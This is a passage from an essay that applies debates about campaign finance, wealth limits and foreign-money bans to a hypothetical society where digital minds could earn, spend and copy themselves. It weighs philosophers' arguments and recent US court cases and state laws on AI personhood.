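Estlund's argument doesn't support that kind of spending. If the digital mind spends $5 million on its own messages, total input rises but no one else's does, and by his assumption decisions get worse. Because voters' time is limited, the new messages would crowd out other people's. The thousandth message from one source is also likely to repeat the first, especially if the source is a group of copies with the same knowledge and aims.

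The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought American campaign advertising was so repetitive and negative that limits on it would deprive voters of nothing. Estlund replies that people learn partly through repetition, and that voters would clearly lose something if the main presidential candidates could spend only as much as a minor candidate like Ralph Nader. But he thinks his principle probably could not justify the inequalities in American politics at the time, which were far smaller than those a very rich digital mind might create.

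### Pevnick's objections to levelling

The legal scholar Richard Hasen has argued that voters should have roughly equal political power. Pevnick (2016), in *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform*, replies that some inequalities of power are harmless. If Hasen's book persuaded the country to change its constitution, Hasen would have had far more influence than most citizens, and nobody should mind. Likewise, presidents have more power than other people because they won an election. This is a good objection to equal influence as such, but it largely doesn't apply to Rawls, whose guarantee of fair value compares citizens with similar gifts and motivation. Pevnick accepts that a principle of equal *opportunity* for influence can distinguish a persuasive author from a rich donor, but doubts how far such a principle can succeed.

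Pevnick also distinguishes formal power, such as a citizen's vote, from informal power, the ability to get others to use their formal power as one wants. Hasen proposed giving every citizen a $100 voucher and limiting what one person could spend on all elections over two years to $500,000. The richest could then spend 5,000 times as much as many others, which Hasen accepted to keep political debate lively. Pevnick imagines the media owner Rupert Murdoch offering every candidate generous free airtime in exchange for 5,000 votes in the next presidential election. This would also enliven debate, but most people would find it much worse. Pevnick concludes that formal and informal power need not follow the same rule.

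The difference matters because a donor still has to win people over. Sheldon Adelson's fortune could not make Newt Gingrich president. A digital mind that supplied most of what voters read would weaken this protection. If the polity gave every copy a vote, a digital mind might also turn money into formal power by paying for hardware to run more copies of itself, which Rupert Murdoch cannot do.

Pevnick (2019), in *Should campaign finance reform aim to level the playing field?*, argues that rival candidates need not have equal funds. Equal time for each side may suit a small meeting, but election campaigns differ from meetings in ways that undermine the comparison. The dangers of corruption and domination by the wealthy are strong reasons for generous public funding, but not for giving each candidate the same amount. Pevnick also thinks that no state could really level the field without objectionable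 restrictions on civil liberties.

The argument is compatible with campaign vouchers. If 1,000 voters each have a $10 voucher and 700 give theirs to one candidate, that candidate receives $7,000 and the rival $3,000. Their funding differs because more voters chose one of them, though every voter had the same amount to give. A society of humans and digital minds could accept this result and still object if the $7,000 had come from one digital mind.

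*Does the Egalitarian Rationale for Campaign Finance Reform Succeed?* (2016), Pevnick's most direct defence of private political spending, draws on John Stuart Mill's idea that open competition between opinions exposes error. The billionaire Ross Perot paid for his own presidential campaigns in 1992 and 1996. Voters who agreed with him gained a candidate who raised neglected issues, and Pevnick thinks that other voters also benefited from hearing a committed advocate of a different view. Campaigns have to repeat a message many times to reach many people, so an advertisement that is stale to some voters is still new to others. Pevnick claims only that these benefits create a presumption against spending limits, which other considerations might outweigh.

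### What voters actually hear

Bennett (2020), in *An epistemic argument for an egalitarian public sphere*, denies even a presumption in favour of more speech. Bennett accepts the aim of helping voters judge well, but argues that extra speech can leave them knowing less of what matters.

The argument starts from voters' limited attention. If campaign spending doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, voters will not spend twice as long thinking about the election. The extra money goes into slicker campaigns and more expensive advertising space, raising the price of being heard until only the rich can afford it. The rich supply a disproportionate share of political money, and they tend to see politics differently from the poor. The ten largest individual donors gave 6% of all US campaign donations in the 2016 cycle, and 1,163 registered donors gave half of the private funding of British parties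 in 2017. When so few people pay for much of what voters notice, voters encounter a narrower range of arguments and evidence.

Bennett illustrates the harm with two voters choosing between a Blue and a Red party. One studies only pro-Blue sources and learns many true things about Blue's strengths and Red's weaknesses. The other learns fewer facts, but they cover the strengths and weaknesses of both parties. The second voter is better placed to choose, even if every pro-Blue source was accurate. A society may therefore contain many opinions and still have badly informed voters, if most of those opinions never reach most people.

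This casts doubt on Estlund's voucher scheme as well as on unlimited spending. In his example, the poorest voters' input nearly quadruples, but the bottom 95%'s share of total input falls from 95% to 70%. If attention is fixed, the share matters more than the amount, and voters will hear less from people like themselves. Estlund's best reply is that $5 per voter may be too little to inform anyone, so more campaigning would increase the attention people pay. Who is right depends on how much campaigning there already is, so Estlund's case looks stronger in a poor town with few leaflets, and Bennett's looks stronger in a presidential race that already fills the airwaves.

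Bennett acknowledges that the argument is strongest for formal election campaigns and weaker for newspapers and broadcasters, which have to please their audiences as well as their owners. Bennett also accepts that greater variety can go too far, since voters would gain little from studying abandoned pseudoscience. The argument does not require the state to judge what anyone says, because Bennett favours combining contribution limits with public funding, and both can apply whatever the message.

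Rich digital minds could make Bennett's worry more or less serious. A thousand copies of one mind might have almost none of the variety in jobs and histories found among a thousand human donors, so their money would narrow debate more than the same money from humans. But a digital mind might notice things that no human candidate had raised, just as Perot's supporters thought he noticed things his rivals had not raised. Voters gain from hearing such a view once or several times, which a moderate cap would still allow. If digital voters had time to read everything, Bennett's objection would apply mainly to human voters.

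### Enough of a say

Political sufficiency is the view that everyone should have enough of a say, even if some have more than others. It gives as strong a reason as political equality does to reject the familiar injustices of democratic history. A state that denied women the vote, for example, gave them less say than men and, by any standard, too little say.

It also suggests a different reading of Estlund's two debates. The problem with giving each side two minutes may be that two minutes is too short. If each side had fifty, the listener would lose little from equal treatment. The example would then be an objection only to equality at a very low level, and egalitarians could meet it by also requiring a decent minimum.

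Defenders of the view argue that it supports one person, one vote, even though it might seem to allow some people extra votes as long as the rest have enough. Their reason is that political power is a *positional* good, meaning that the value of a person's share depends on how much others have. Someone with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, but an inferior if everyone else has two. In a decision between two people, someone with 49% of the voting power has no more control than someone with 1%. Defenders also hold that more income or better health cannot make up for too little political power, because having enough of one important thing does not compensate for having too little of another.

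The obvious difficulty for sufficientarians is a small inequality in a large electorate. If one randomly chosen person among five million has two votes, the others still seem to have enough of a say. Sufficientarians reply that either the extra vote is too slight to affect anyone's ability to protect their interests or stand as an equal, in which case egalitarians have no serious complaint, or it does affect these things, in which case the others have too little. The second claim is less secure than the first. A person could be slightly less able than someone else to protect their interests and still be able to protect them well enough. Denying this assumes that only an equal share is ever enough.

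If that assumption is right, sufficiency may seem to be the same as equality. Its defenders answer that the two views still give different reasons. Equality alone cannot explain why giving everyone a vote is better than giving nobody one, since people are equal in both cases. Suppose also that one person has one vote and everyone else has two. This seems worse than one person having two votes while everyone else has one. Egalitarians can explain the first case by adding that people should have some say, but this borrows part of the sufficientarian view.

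Because political influence is positional, sufficiency is more demanding in a polity with digital minds than its name suggests. Suppose each human has one unit of influence and a digital mind has 1,000, and treat units as votes, which is a crude simplification. Among 500 humans, the digital mind decides everything. Among 5,000, it wins unless more than 60% of the humans oppose it. Among five million, it holds about 0.02% of all influence and will rarely change a result. But if 5,000 such minds agreed, they would match the five million humans combined. Whether a thousandth of another member's influence is enough therefore depends on how many powerful members there are and how often they act together.

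Even when every vote is equal, a polity that keeps admitting new voters can also dilute each vote until nobody seems to have enough of a say. Defenders of sufficiency accept that there may be reasonable limits to the size of an electorate, but their view does not specify who should be left out once a limit is reached. Reaching such a limit is a remote concern for humans, but digital minds could do so quickly by copying themselves.

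An equal vote also does not guarantee enough political influence. In their introduction to *Wealth and Power*, Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen describe a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy questions before the US Congress. The preferences of citizens on median incomes had no statistically significant effect on what Congress did, although those citizens could vote. If those citizens had too little influence, human voters could also have too little alongside digital minds, even if the digital minds cast no extra votes.

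Some political goods are less positional than votes. Estlund remarks that nobody becomes less articulate because someone else is more so. Likewise, a human's understanding of a housing bill is not reduced because a digital mind read it a thousand times faster. But when one member gains a council seat or more of voters' free time, another usually loses it. A sufficientarian could therefore accept that some members study legislation a thousand times faster than others, but object to a far smaller gap in how long voters spend listening to them.

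## The case for spreading wealth rather than regulating politics

Spending caps and vouchers leave private fortunes intact and try to limit their political influence. Some philosophers think no such measure lasts long, because the people with the most reason to undermine it are also the best placed to do so. They conclude that fair value requires limits on inequality of wealth itself. They were writing about humans, so extending their arguments to digital minds is an inference.

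### Rawls's alternatives to welfare-state capitalism

Many readers took Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* for a defence of welfare-state capitalism, which combines private ownership of the economy with a safety net for people who do badly in the market. Rawls accepted some responsibility for the misunderstanding. As Edmundson recounts, he later rejected the system, mainly because it does not guarantee fair value and allows unlimited inequality of wealth. He also expected that people who lost out would come to be seen as dependents instead of equal partners, even if their benefits were generous.

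Rawls thought two other systems could satisfy his principles. A *property-owning democracy* keeps private ownership of productive assets, such as factories and land, but spreads it widely among citizens. Under *liberal socialism* the public owns the main productive assets, while citizens keep their political rights and markets still set prices. He thought the choice between them should depend on each country's history and traditions.

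Suppose digital minds take over the driving of a city's buses. Under welfare-state capitalism, the redundant drivers would receive a benefit. In a property-owning democracy, they would already own shares in businesses, perhaps including the bus company, and would go on receiving dividends. Under liberal socialism, the company would belong to the public and the drivers would have the same say over it as everyone else. Their incomes might be the same in all three cases, but under welfare-state capitalism they would have no control over the economy that supported them.

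### Edmundson's case for public ownership

Edmundson argues that Rawls should have insisted on liberal socialism. The argument uses Rawls's idea of a constitutional convention, whose delegates know the general facts about their society but not their own place in it. They know that people tend to turn economic advantages into political ones, and use political power to gain more economic advantages. They also know that, as Rawls wrote, constitutional governments have never seriously tried to stop this. They would therefore be reckless to leave the question of ownership to a later legislature, because by then everyone will know what they personally stand to gain.

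Spending caps and public funding would not reassure these delegates, because rich citizens can oppose such laws, weaken them, or gain enough influence over the courts to have them struck down. Edmundson adds that people can easily check whether the public owns the main productive assets, but will argue endlessly about whether someone's fortune is large enough to endanger other people's political liberties. Incomes could still differ under public ownership, because the right to control an asset is separate from the right to receive income from it.

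Being able to check easily who owns a bank gives Edmundson's argument only limited support, because fair value concerns who has influence. Public ownership could give a great deal of influence to the officials who run the bank. The philosopher Michael Walzer warned that when a state uses its power to hold down private wealth, people will compete for control of the state instead. Edmundson's argument therefore works only if citizens can control those officials on roughly equal terms, which is much of what fair value was supposed to secure.

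### An upper limit on wealth

A less drastic proposal is to limit how much any one person may own. Robeyns (2023), in *Having Too Much*, calls this view limitarianism. She defines people as rich if they have more money than they need to flourish fully, and calls the extra "surplus money". A poor person who gives $100 to a campaign may have to go without food, but a rich person can spend surplus money on politics without living less well. Rich people are therefore able and likely to spend it on parties, lobbyists, newspapers and think tanks. Those who own large firms can also threaten to move production abroad if they dislike a law.

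Robeyns accepts that campaign laws are necessary but thinks they cannot be enough, because so much influence bypasses formal institutions. On this view, caps on political spending could not replace limits on wealth, even though they would let the rich keep more of their money. The philosopher Dean Machin suggests giving the very rich a choice between a 100% tax on wealth above some level and the loss of some political rights. But a billionaire who gave up the right to vote could still pay for a research institute, or might know the finance minister from school.

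Alexandru Volacu and Adelin Dumitru object that capping wealth by taxing everything above a line at 100% discourages productive people from working and so leaves less money for urgent needs. Timmer (2018), in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*, replies that other taxes could limit fortunes with less damage. Under a scheme named after the economist Eugenio Rignano, people may pass on much of what they earned themselves but less of what they inherited, so they have a reason to work and old fortunes shrink. This is a good answer for humans, but the tax would never reach the fortune of a digital mind that never died, because it would never leave an inheritance.

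Volacu and Dumitru also point out that even if everyone had €100,000, some would spend it on holidays and others on politics. Timmer answers that a wealth limit is only a partial remedy. Rawls would have an easier reply, because his guarantee compares equally motivated people, and someone who prefers holidays has not lost a fair chance of influence.

A more damaging criticism is that the limit targets the wrong thing. Huseby (2023), in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, notes that if everyone were equally super-rich, their surplus money would not threaten political equality. The danger comes from the gap between people, which can be wide even when nobody is above the line. Caranti and Alì (2021), in a paper also titled *The Limits of Limitarianism*, object similarly that if the line were €200,000 a year, a person just below it could give up a few comforts and easily outspend someone on €20,000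 on politics. They would instead limit the ratio between the best-off and worst-off groups, and set that limit using evidence about when economic gaps turn into political domination.

A ratio also suits digital minds better, because it is unclear what such a mind would need to flourish. Its basic needs are cheap, which suggests that a few hundred dollars a year might make it rich. But it could keep benefiting from money long after a human had enough, because it can buy hardware that gives it more thinking time. By Robeyns's definition, it might then have no surplus even with enough money to pay for every campaign in the country.

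### Freiman's objection

Freiman (2012), in *Equal Political Liberties*, argues that measures to equalise wealth may worsen political inequality. Freiman uses "capture" to mean acquiring political power for private gain. People need a motive as well as the means to do this, and equalising measures strengthen the motive in two ways.

The first is that higher taxes raise the opportunity cost of staying out of politics. Suppose a business owner owes $100,000 in tax and could get an exemption by spending $150,000 on lobbyists. The exemption isn't worth buying, but if the tax bill doubles to $200,000, buying it saves $50,000. Freiman compares this to a bar where customers tip the bartender in return for free drinks. The bar's owner would be foolish to raise drink prices in response, because that would make the illicit deal more attractive.

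The second is a substitution effect. Higher taxes reduce the reward for making money in business, so some ambitious people will put their effort into politics instead.

An egalitarian will answer that equalising wealth also takes away the money that pays for lobbyists. Freiman replies that most proposals would only reduce inequality, and that we can't assume complete equalisation would succeed, since the rich would use their influence to prevent it. Freiman concludes only that political equality gives us some reason to equalise wealth and some reason not to, and that we need social science to tell which is stronger in practice.

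A simple calculation suggests that the effect of equalisation on capture spending depends on how far equalisation goes. Suppose someone earns $1 million a year, has no savings and can buy complete exemption from next year's tax. At a tax rate of 30%, the exemption is worth $300,000, which they can afford. At 60% it is worth $600,000, but they have only $400,000 left after tax. At 80% they have only $200,000. Spending on capture therefore rises under moderate taxation, as Freiman predicts, but falls when taxation is heavy. Someone with a large fortune could pay the full value of the exemption at any tax rate, which is a reason to tax accumulated wealth as well as income.

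Freiman's argument also leaves out motives unrelated to redistribution. In one of Freiman's own examples, oil companies lobby for subsidies, which they would want even if taxes were very low. Unequal influence can arise even when nobody is deliberately pursuing private gain. Freiman holds that in a society of fair-minded citizens the rich would not use their wealth to dominate politics, so there would be no need to equalise wealth. But Timmer cites research showing that people tend to judge themselves and their own interests too favourably. A rich person may sincerely believe that low taxes are best for everyone and pay for a campaign to say so. Poorer citizens who disagree would still have less influence.

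The substitution effect would probably be stronger among digital minds. An engineer who leaves business for lobbying has to learn a new trade and make new contacts. A digital mind already skilled at both business and lobbying could move a thousand copies from commercial to political work in an afternoon if a new tax made that worthwhile.

### A basic income for humans and digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom discuss redistribution in terms of welfare, not fair value, but the problem they identify applies to any attempt to spread wealth in a society of humans and digital minds. Copying digital minds may drive wages below what a human can live on. A common proposal for people who lose their jobs to AI is a universal basic income, an equal, tax-funded payment to everyone. If digital minds have an equal claim to it, copying can exhaust the budget.

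Suppose a country of one million humans has $24 billion a year to distribute, and a human needs $12,000 a year to survive. In Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, one human's monthly budget is enough to run ten digital minds for a year. If all living costs follow that ratio, a digital mind needs $100 a year.

| Digital minds | Equal income per member | Share of a human's living costs | Multiple of a digital mind's running costs |
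|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | 200% | n/a |
| 1 million | $12,000 | 100% | 120 |
| 9 million | $2,400 | 20% | 24 |
| 239 million | $100 | 0.8% | 1 |

A population of one million digital minds would reach 239 million in fewer than eight doublings. Paying everyone $12,000 would then require 120 times the original budget. Digital minds might produce enough to make that possible, but taxing their wages would raise little if those wages barely covered their running costs. Most of the money would have to come from the owners of hardware, land and other scarce resources.

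Equal incomes would also leave humans and digital minds with unequal amounts to spend on politics. If both receive $12,000 a year, the human has nothing left after living costs, while the digital mind has $11,900 that it could spend on campaigning. Adjusting payments to need would not obviously help humans either, because if the aim is to buy as much life as possible, $100 supports a digital mind for a year and a human for about three days.

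Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a polity could avoid this problem by favouring humans over digital minds with at least as strong a claim, by restricting copying, or by doing both. They defend restrictions by asking what humans would do if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely limit the practice, perhaps by issuing permits or by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child. The choice between permits and deposits matters for fair value. If the deposit covered twenty years of running costs, or $2,000 per copy, a digital mind with $20 million could make 10,000 copies while a poor one could make none. An equal quota of permits would avoid this inequality, provided nobody could sell them.

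Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise over how to divide all resources between humans and digital minds that gain far more welfare from them. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare would find the last option almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. If total wealth grew a million times over, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's total wealth. Reserving a share for humans would also stop it from being diluted as digital minds are copied, since new copies would draw only on the digital share.

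The split does much less for political equality. If there were as many humans as digital minds, the average digital mind would have 9,999 times as much wealth as the average human. Humans would live comfortably but have almost no political influence, which is close to what Rawls disliked about welfare-state capitalism. If digital minds outnumbered humans by 9,999 to one, average wealth would be equal, but humans would be a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that humans would then need some way to keep their share, and they suggest, as one approach, creating a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. That might keep humans safe, but only because of what the digital minds wanted, rather than through any influence humans had themselves.

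### Computing hardware as a means of production

Edmundson's proposal covers only the "commanding heights" of the economy. The phrase dates from Lenin's policy of the 1920s, under which the state kept assets such as land and transport and left small-scale production to the market. Large data centres would probably qualify in an economy where digital minds did most of the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. It recommends spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries to prevent extreme concentrations of power. This is closer to a property-owning democracy than to public ownership, but it would spread control among countries, and a few people in each might still own everything.

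A digital mind, however, also needs hardware to stay alive. Rawls counted the right to personal property as a basic liberty because independence and self-respect depend on it, and a digital mind's claim to the processor it runs on seems at least as strong as a human's claim to a home. A constitution could therefore treat enough hardware to run each member at an ordinary speed as personal property, and large holdings beyond that as means of production. This boundary would be hard to enforce, because the same chips could run their owner in the morning and a thousand employees in the afternoon. The law would have to measure how much computing each member controlled instead of classifying each machine as one or the other.

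Public ownership of data centres would pose a risk to digital minds that public ownership does not pose to humans. A government that owned every data centre could slow down or switch off its digital opponents, whereas a government that owns a steelworks can dismiss a worker who votes against it. A private owner with the same control would be just as dangerous. Digital minds would therefore need an enforceable right to keep running before they could safely vote against the interests of whoever owned the data centres.

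## The case for barring digital minds' money as foreign money is barred

A country could let digital minds keep what they earn but forbid them to spend it on elections. This would protect elections without reshaping the economy, as limiting private fortunes or taking data centres into public ownership would. The United States already applies such a rule to most foreign citizens. The rationale is that a self-governing people may decide who takes part, and that outsiders have no claim to influence the result. Because outsiders may spend nothing, legislators also do not have to decide how much influence is too much.

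### What the American ban covers

Federal law (52 U.S.C. § 30121) forbids foreign nationals to give money or anything else of value to a political party or in connection with a federal, state or local election. They also may not make independent expenditures, which are spending for or against a candidate without coordinating with any candidate or party. Anyone who asks a foreign national for such a gift, or accepts one, also breaks the law.

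Foreign nationals include foreign governments, foreign companies, and individuals who are neither Americans nor lawful permanent residents. Permanent residents (green-card holders) are immigrants who may live in the country indefinitely. Under federal law they may spend on elections as citizens do, but an engineer on a three-year visa may not give a candidate $10.

In 1966 Congress barred agents of foreign governments and entities from contributing to candidates, and in 1974 it extended the ban to all foreign nationals. A Senate committee later found that foreign citizens had bought access to officials through gifts to parties in the 1996 election cycle, and that the Chinese government had tried to influence elections by financing campaigns. In 2002 Congress therefore widened the ban to cover gifts to parties and independent expenditures. According to a 2011 summary by the Federal Election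 Commission, a knowing and wilful violation could bring up to five years in prison (FEC 2011).

### *Bluman* and democratic self-government

Two young professionals on temporary work visas challenged the ban in court. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer in New York, wanted to give money to three candidates and hand out flyers for Barack Obama in Central Park. Asenath Steiman, a hospital doctor with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to support Republican candidates and a conservative group. Neither was rich or acting for a government, so the court had to decide whether the law could exclude outsiders even when their money posed no obvious danger.

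Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote the opinion upholding the ban, *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (Kavanaugh, 2011). He assumed that the ban had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Supreme Court had already let governments bar foreign citizens from voting, sitting on juries, and working as police officers, probation officers or public-school teachers, because it considered these activities part of democratic self-government. Kavanaugh reasoned that paying for an election campaign is at least as close to self-government as supervising people on probation, so a government may bar foreign citizens from that too.

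Bluman and Steiman pointed out that many groups may spend money on elections in which they cannot vote, such as children, American companies and residents of other states. Kavanaugh replied that the ban exists to limit participation by non-Americans, not non-voters, and that all these groups belong to the American political community. He thought Congress could reasonably treat permanent residents as closer to citizens, because they have a long-term stake in the country and may serve in its armed forces. Temporary residents, in his view, owe their primary loyalty to other countries, whose interests may conflict with those of the United States.

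This reasoning permits much more than a spending cap. American courts usually accept limits on contributions more readily than limits on independent expenditures, because they think money given to a candidate is more likely to corrupt. Kavanaugh noted that this distinction did not matter here, since the ban was meant to prevent foreign influence. He also found the ban compatible with *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not restrict political spending merely because the speaker is a corporation.

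Kavanaugh read the ban as covering only money for candidates, parties and express advocacy, meaning messages that can reasonably be read only as appeals to vote for or against a candidate. Bluman could therefore still pay for an advertisement arguing that a tax was unjust. Kavanaugh did not decide whether Congress could also ban such issue advocacy, or when a company with foreign shareholders counts as foreign. He warned that extending the ban to permanent residents would raise "substantial questions". The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2012 without writing an opinion.

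Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* objects that a foreign government can now spend millions in secret if it avoids phrases like "vote for". This describes the gap fairly, but closing it would also do harm. Nearly every political question comes up in some election, so a ban on issue advocacy could stop a foreign resident from paying to say almost anything about public affairs.

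### Attempts to extend the ban in Ohio and Maine

In 2024, Ohio barred all non-citizens, including permanent residents, from spending on candidates for state office or on statewide ballot measures. The federal ban on foreign spending exempts permanent residents, and Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Upholds Ohio Ban on Political Contributions by Green Card Holders* explains that the FEC does not apply it to ballot measures. Many states have recently banned foreign spending on ballot measures, but only Ohio's law covers permanent residents.

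A federal district judge blocked the Ohio law for violating permanent residents' freedom of speech. An appeals court then let Ohio enforce it while the case continued. Writing for the appeals court in *OPAWL*, Thapar (2024) accepted that permanent residents have free-speech rights but held that the government's interest in excluding outsiders covers all noncitizens.

Part of Thapar's argument depends on how many people the law covers. Courts strike down a whole law as overbroad only if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Ohio's law covers non-citizens everywhere in the world, and Thapar calculated that the 11 million US permanent residents were only about 0.14% of them. By this measure, the law would not be overbroad even if it violated the rights of every permanent resident. The same test would be alarming if digital minds could copy themselves.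 Suppose a ban covered ten million digital minds with a good claim to take part in politics and ten billion copies with none. The ban would be unjust to only about 0.1% of those it covered, and more copies would lower that share without helping the ten million.

In September 2025, a second panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio by two votes to one in *OPAWL—Building AAPI Feminist Leadership v. Yost*. The majority admitted they were unsure whether the question had a clearly right answer under Supreme Court precedent. They thought the original meaning of the Constitution was clearer, because the clause they believe should protect free speech against the states refers to "citizens" rather than "persons". On that reading, a digital mind without citizenship could not use the clause to defend its speech against a state, whatever its abilities or interests.

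The dissenting judge, Andre Mathis, objected that Ohio had produced media reports and speculation about foreign money but no evidence of a problem with the state's roughly 160,000 permanent residents. The challengers and Ohio agreed to end the case in November 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Challenge to Ohio's Ban on Foreign Campaign Donations Is Dropped* (2025), so the law survived without a final court ruling on whether it is constitutional.

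Maine's attempt to extend the ban to companies has fared worse. In November 2023, voters approved a law against election spending by foreign governments and companies those governments influence. According to the Maine Ethics Commission, the law covers a company if a foreign government, or an entity it majority-owns, holds at least 5% of the company or takes part in its decisions about election spending. Two electric utilities, media associations and a group of voters sued. A district court blocked the law in February 2024, and an appeals court agreed in July 2025 that the challengers were likely to succeed (Montecalvo 2025).

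A 5% threshold can bar a company from spending on politics even if its other shareholders are all American. It may also deter companies that the law does not cover. Maine Public (2025) quotes another judge on the case, Seth Aframe, who expected companies to avoid political speech because they could face criminal penalties for misjudging politics in "a faraway place". Free Speech For People, a campaign group that supports the law, answers that outsiders cannot tell when foreign shareholders sway a company because companies keep such decisions secret. That secrecy is a good reason to make companies disclose more, but it does not show that a 5% owner usually sways the company's decisions.

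By October 2026, a district judge had permanently blocked important parts of the law but had granted the companies only part of what they wanted (Erikson 2026, *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine's Decision*).

Courts have so far been more willing to let states exclude foreign individuals than partly foreign companies. Ohio did not try to exclude American companies with foreign owners, so such a company may spend its own money on the race for governor, while a nurse with a green card may not give $20 to a candidate. If courts treated digital minds similarly, a state could bar a digital mind from spending its savings on an election but might struggle to bar spending by a company in which the mind held shares.

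### Digital minds as outsiders

Suppose the digital mind with $20 million is not a member of the polity, and a legislature copies the federal ban with "digital mind" in place of "foreign national". The digital mind could no longer give money to a council candidate or pay for leaflets supporting one. Under Kavanaugh's reading of the federal ban, it could still spend all of its money telling voters that the town needs a data centre, as long as it did not in effect tell them whom to elect.

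Even the narrow version might restrict more than the legislature intended. If computing counted as campaign spending, a limit of zero would bar the digital mind from recommending a candidate even when a voter asked. The question of whether computing counts as spending also arises under a spending cap.

Kavanaugh's reasons for excluding temporary residents also fit digital minds poorly. Bluman, a Canadian citizen, had a political community elsewhere. A digital mind that had only ever run in Ohio might have no other country to be loyal to, and it could have a longer stake in the state's future than any human. In these respects it resembles a permanent resident more than a visitor.

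Loyalty could still be a problem if a company or foreign government had designed the digital mind to serve it. This would be a reason to exclude digital minds that someone else controls, but not those that have formed their own views and can act on them.

A defender of the ban could answer that a polity may bar outsiders' money without showing that they are disloyal. The Supreme Court has described the exclusion of foreign citizens as part of a community's "process of political self-definition", and a human polity might define itself as human. But the power to exclude outsiders does not settle whether digital minds are outsiders. A polity that counted women or a religious minority as outsiders could have defended a ban on their money in the same way.

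If digital minds are members of the political community, the ban on foreign money gives no grounds for barring theirs. Kavanaugh accepted that a law justified for foreign citizens may not be justified for Americans. The legislature would then need another reason to bar digital minds' money, such as the size of their fortunes or their ability to copy themselves, and it would have to ask whether it would accept the same rule for humans with the same wealth or abilities.

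### The cost of excluding those who live under the law

Permanent residents show why a polity should hesitate to bar someone's political spending even when it is confident that they are not a citizen. They obey its laws, pay its taxes and may fight in its wars. In his dissent in the Ohio case, Mathis noted that about 90,000 of the state's 160,000 permanent residents were eligible for citizenship. Those residents could apply for citizenship and so escape the ban. A digital mind might have no route to citizenship, so its exclusion could last for its whole existence.

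A digital mind might also have more at stake than most voters. On the day Maine's voters approved the ban on foreign-influenced spending, they also voted on a proposal that Versant Power (2025), one of the two utilities, said put its "very existence" on the ballot. The ban had not yet taken effect, but it would have kept Versant from paying to defend itself in a future vote of the same kind. If a company's wish to argue for its survival deserves some weight, a digital mind's wish to argue against a law allowing its deletion must deserve much more, assuming it has interests of its own.

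Human voters could also lose out under such a ban. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rereading Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* argues that the law could protect foreign speech without recognising that foreign speakers have rights, partly because citizens may want to hear it. A voter deciding how the law should treat digital minds would have good reason to want to hear from one. This supports letting non-members spend on issue advocacy, perhaps up to a cap, and completely banning only their money for candidates.

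### Owners and intermediaries

A ban on someone's money works only as well as the rules that stop them from giving it through other people. The federal ban covers gifts that foreign nationals make "directly or indirectly". A companion rule, 52 U.S.C. § 30122, covers conduit donations by making it illegal to give money in another person's name, to knowingly let someone use one's name for such a gift, or to knowingly accept one.

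Suppose a digital mind gives 1,000 people $500 each to donate to a candidate. Everyone who knowingly took part in moving that $500,000 has broken the law. But suppose it instead hires 1,000 people who already like the candidate and overpays each of them by $500. If they then donate without being told to, a prosecutor will find it very hard to show that the money wasn't their own. Nobody can say with confidence how often conduit donations succeed, because a successful one looks like any other gift and prosecutions reveal only the ones that failed.

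Strict rules on indirect giving also affect people they were not meant to stop. One of the challengers in Ohio, a US citizen married to a permanent resident, feared prosecution if he donated from their joint bank account. Belinski and Koegel (2025) warned that political action committees, which collect money to spend on elections, would have to stay out of Ohio's elections if they accepted permanent residents' lawful donations. The state then issued guidance on how to comply. In an economy where digital minds did much of the work, most humans would receive money from digital minds that were their customers, employers or tenants, so almost every bank account would, like that couple's, mix permitted and barred money.

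Separate accounts are a common solution, and the Sixth Circuit judges thought Ohio could reasonably expect non-profit groups to use them. Such accounts keep forbidden money out of a campaign, but not necessarily its effects. Suppose a group receives $600,000 from humans and $400,000 from digital minds. It spends $500,000 on rent and research and $500,000 on an election, all of it from the human account. Without the digital minds' donations, it would have had only $100,000 left for the election after rent and research, so those donations added $400,000 to the campaign.

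The ban would have a larger gap if the law treated digital minds as property. The $20 million a digital mind earns would then belong to its owner, and an owner who is a citizen could spend it on elections as freely as any other wealth. Closing this gap would mean restricting what citizens do with their own money, which the argument from self-government cannot justify. A ban modelled on the foreign one therefore matters mainly if digital minds may own property but are not members of the political community.

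### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some US states have moved to rule that situation out by denying AI systems legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties. Such bans have become law in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026), according to AI Frontiers. Idaho's law also covers animals and the environment, and the debate over it was mostly about them. Later bills focus on AI. The Missouri House's *HB 1462*, for instance, would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and bar them from being anyone's spouse. Oklahoma's House passed its own bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

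The proposal closest to a ban on political speech is a March 2026 Minnesota bill that would ask voters to amend the state constitution so that AI agents have no right to free speech (Bomboy 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*). Critics feared that it might also restrict people who use AI tools to produce their own speech.

Supporters of these measures want to keep humans accountable for harm that AI systems cause, to protect children, and in some cases to uphold a religious view of humanity. An Ohio sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, argued that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. Another concern is that judges could recognize AI personhood on their own, which a statute prevents. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, notes that law develops by analogy and that the rights of corporations could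 provide a precedent for AI personhood.

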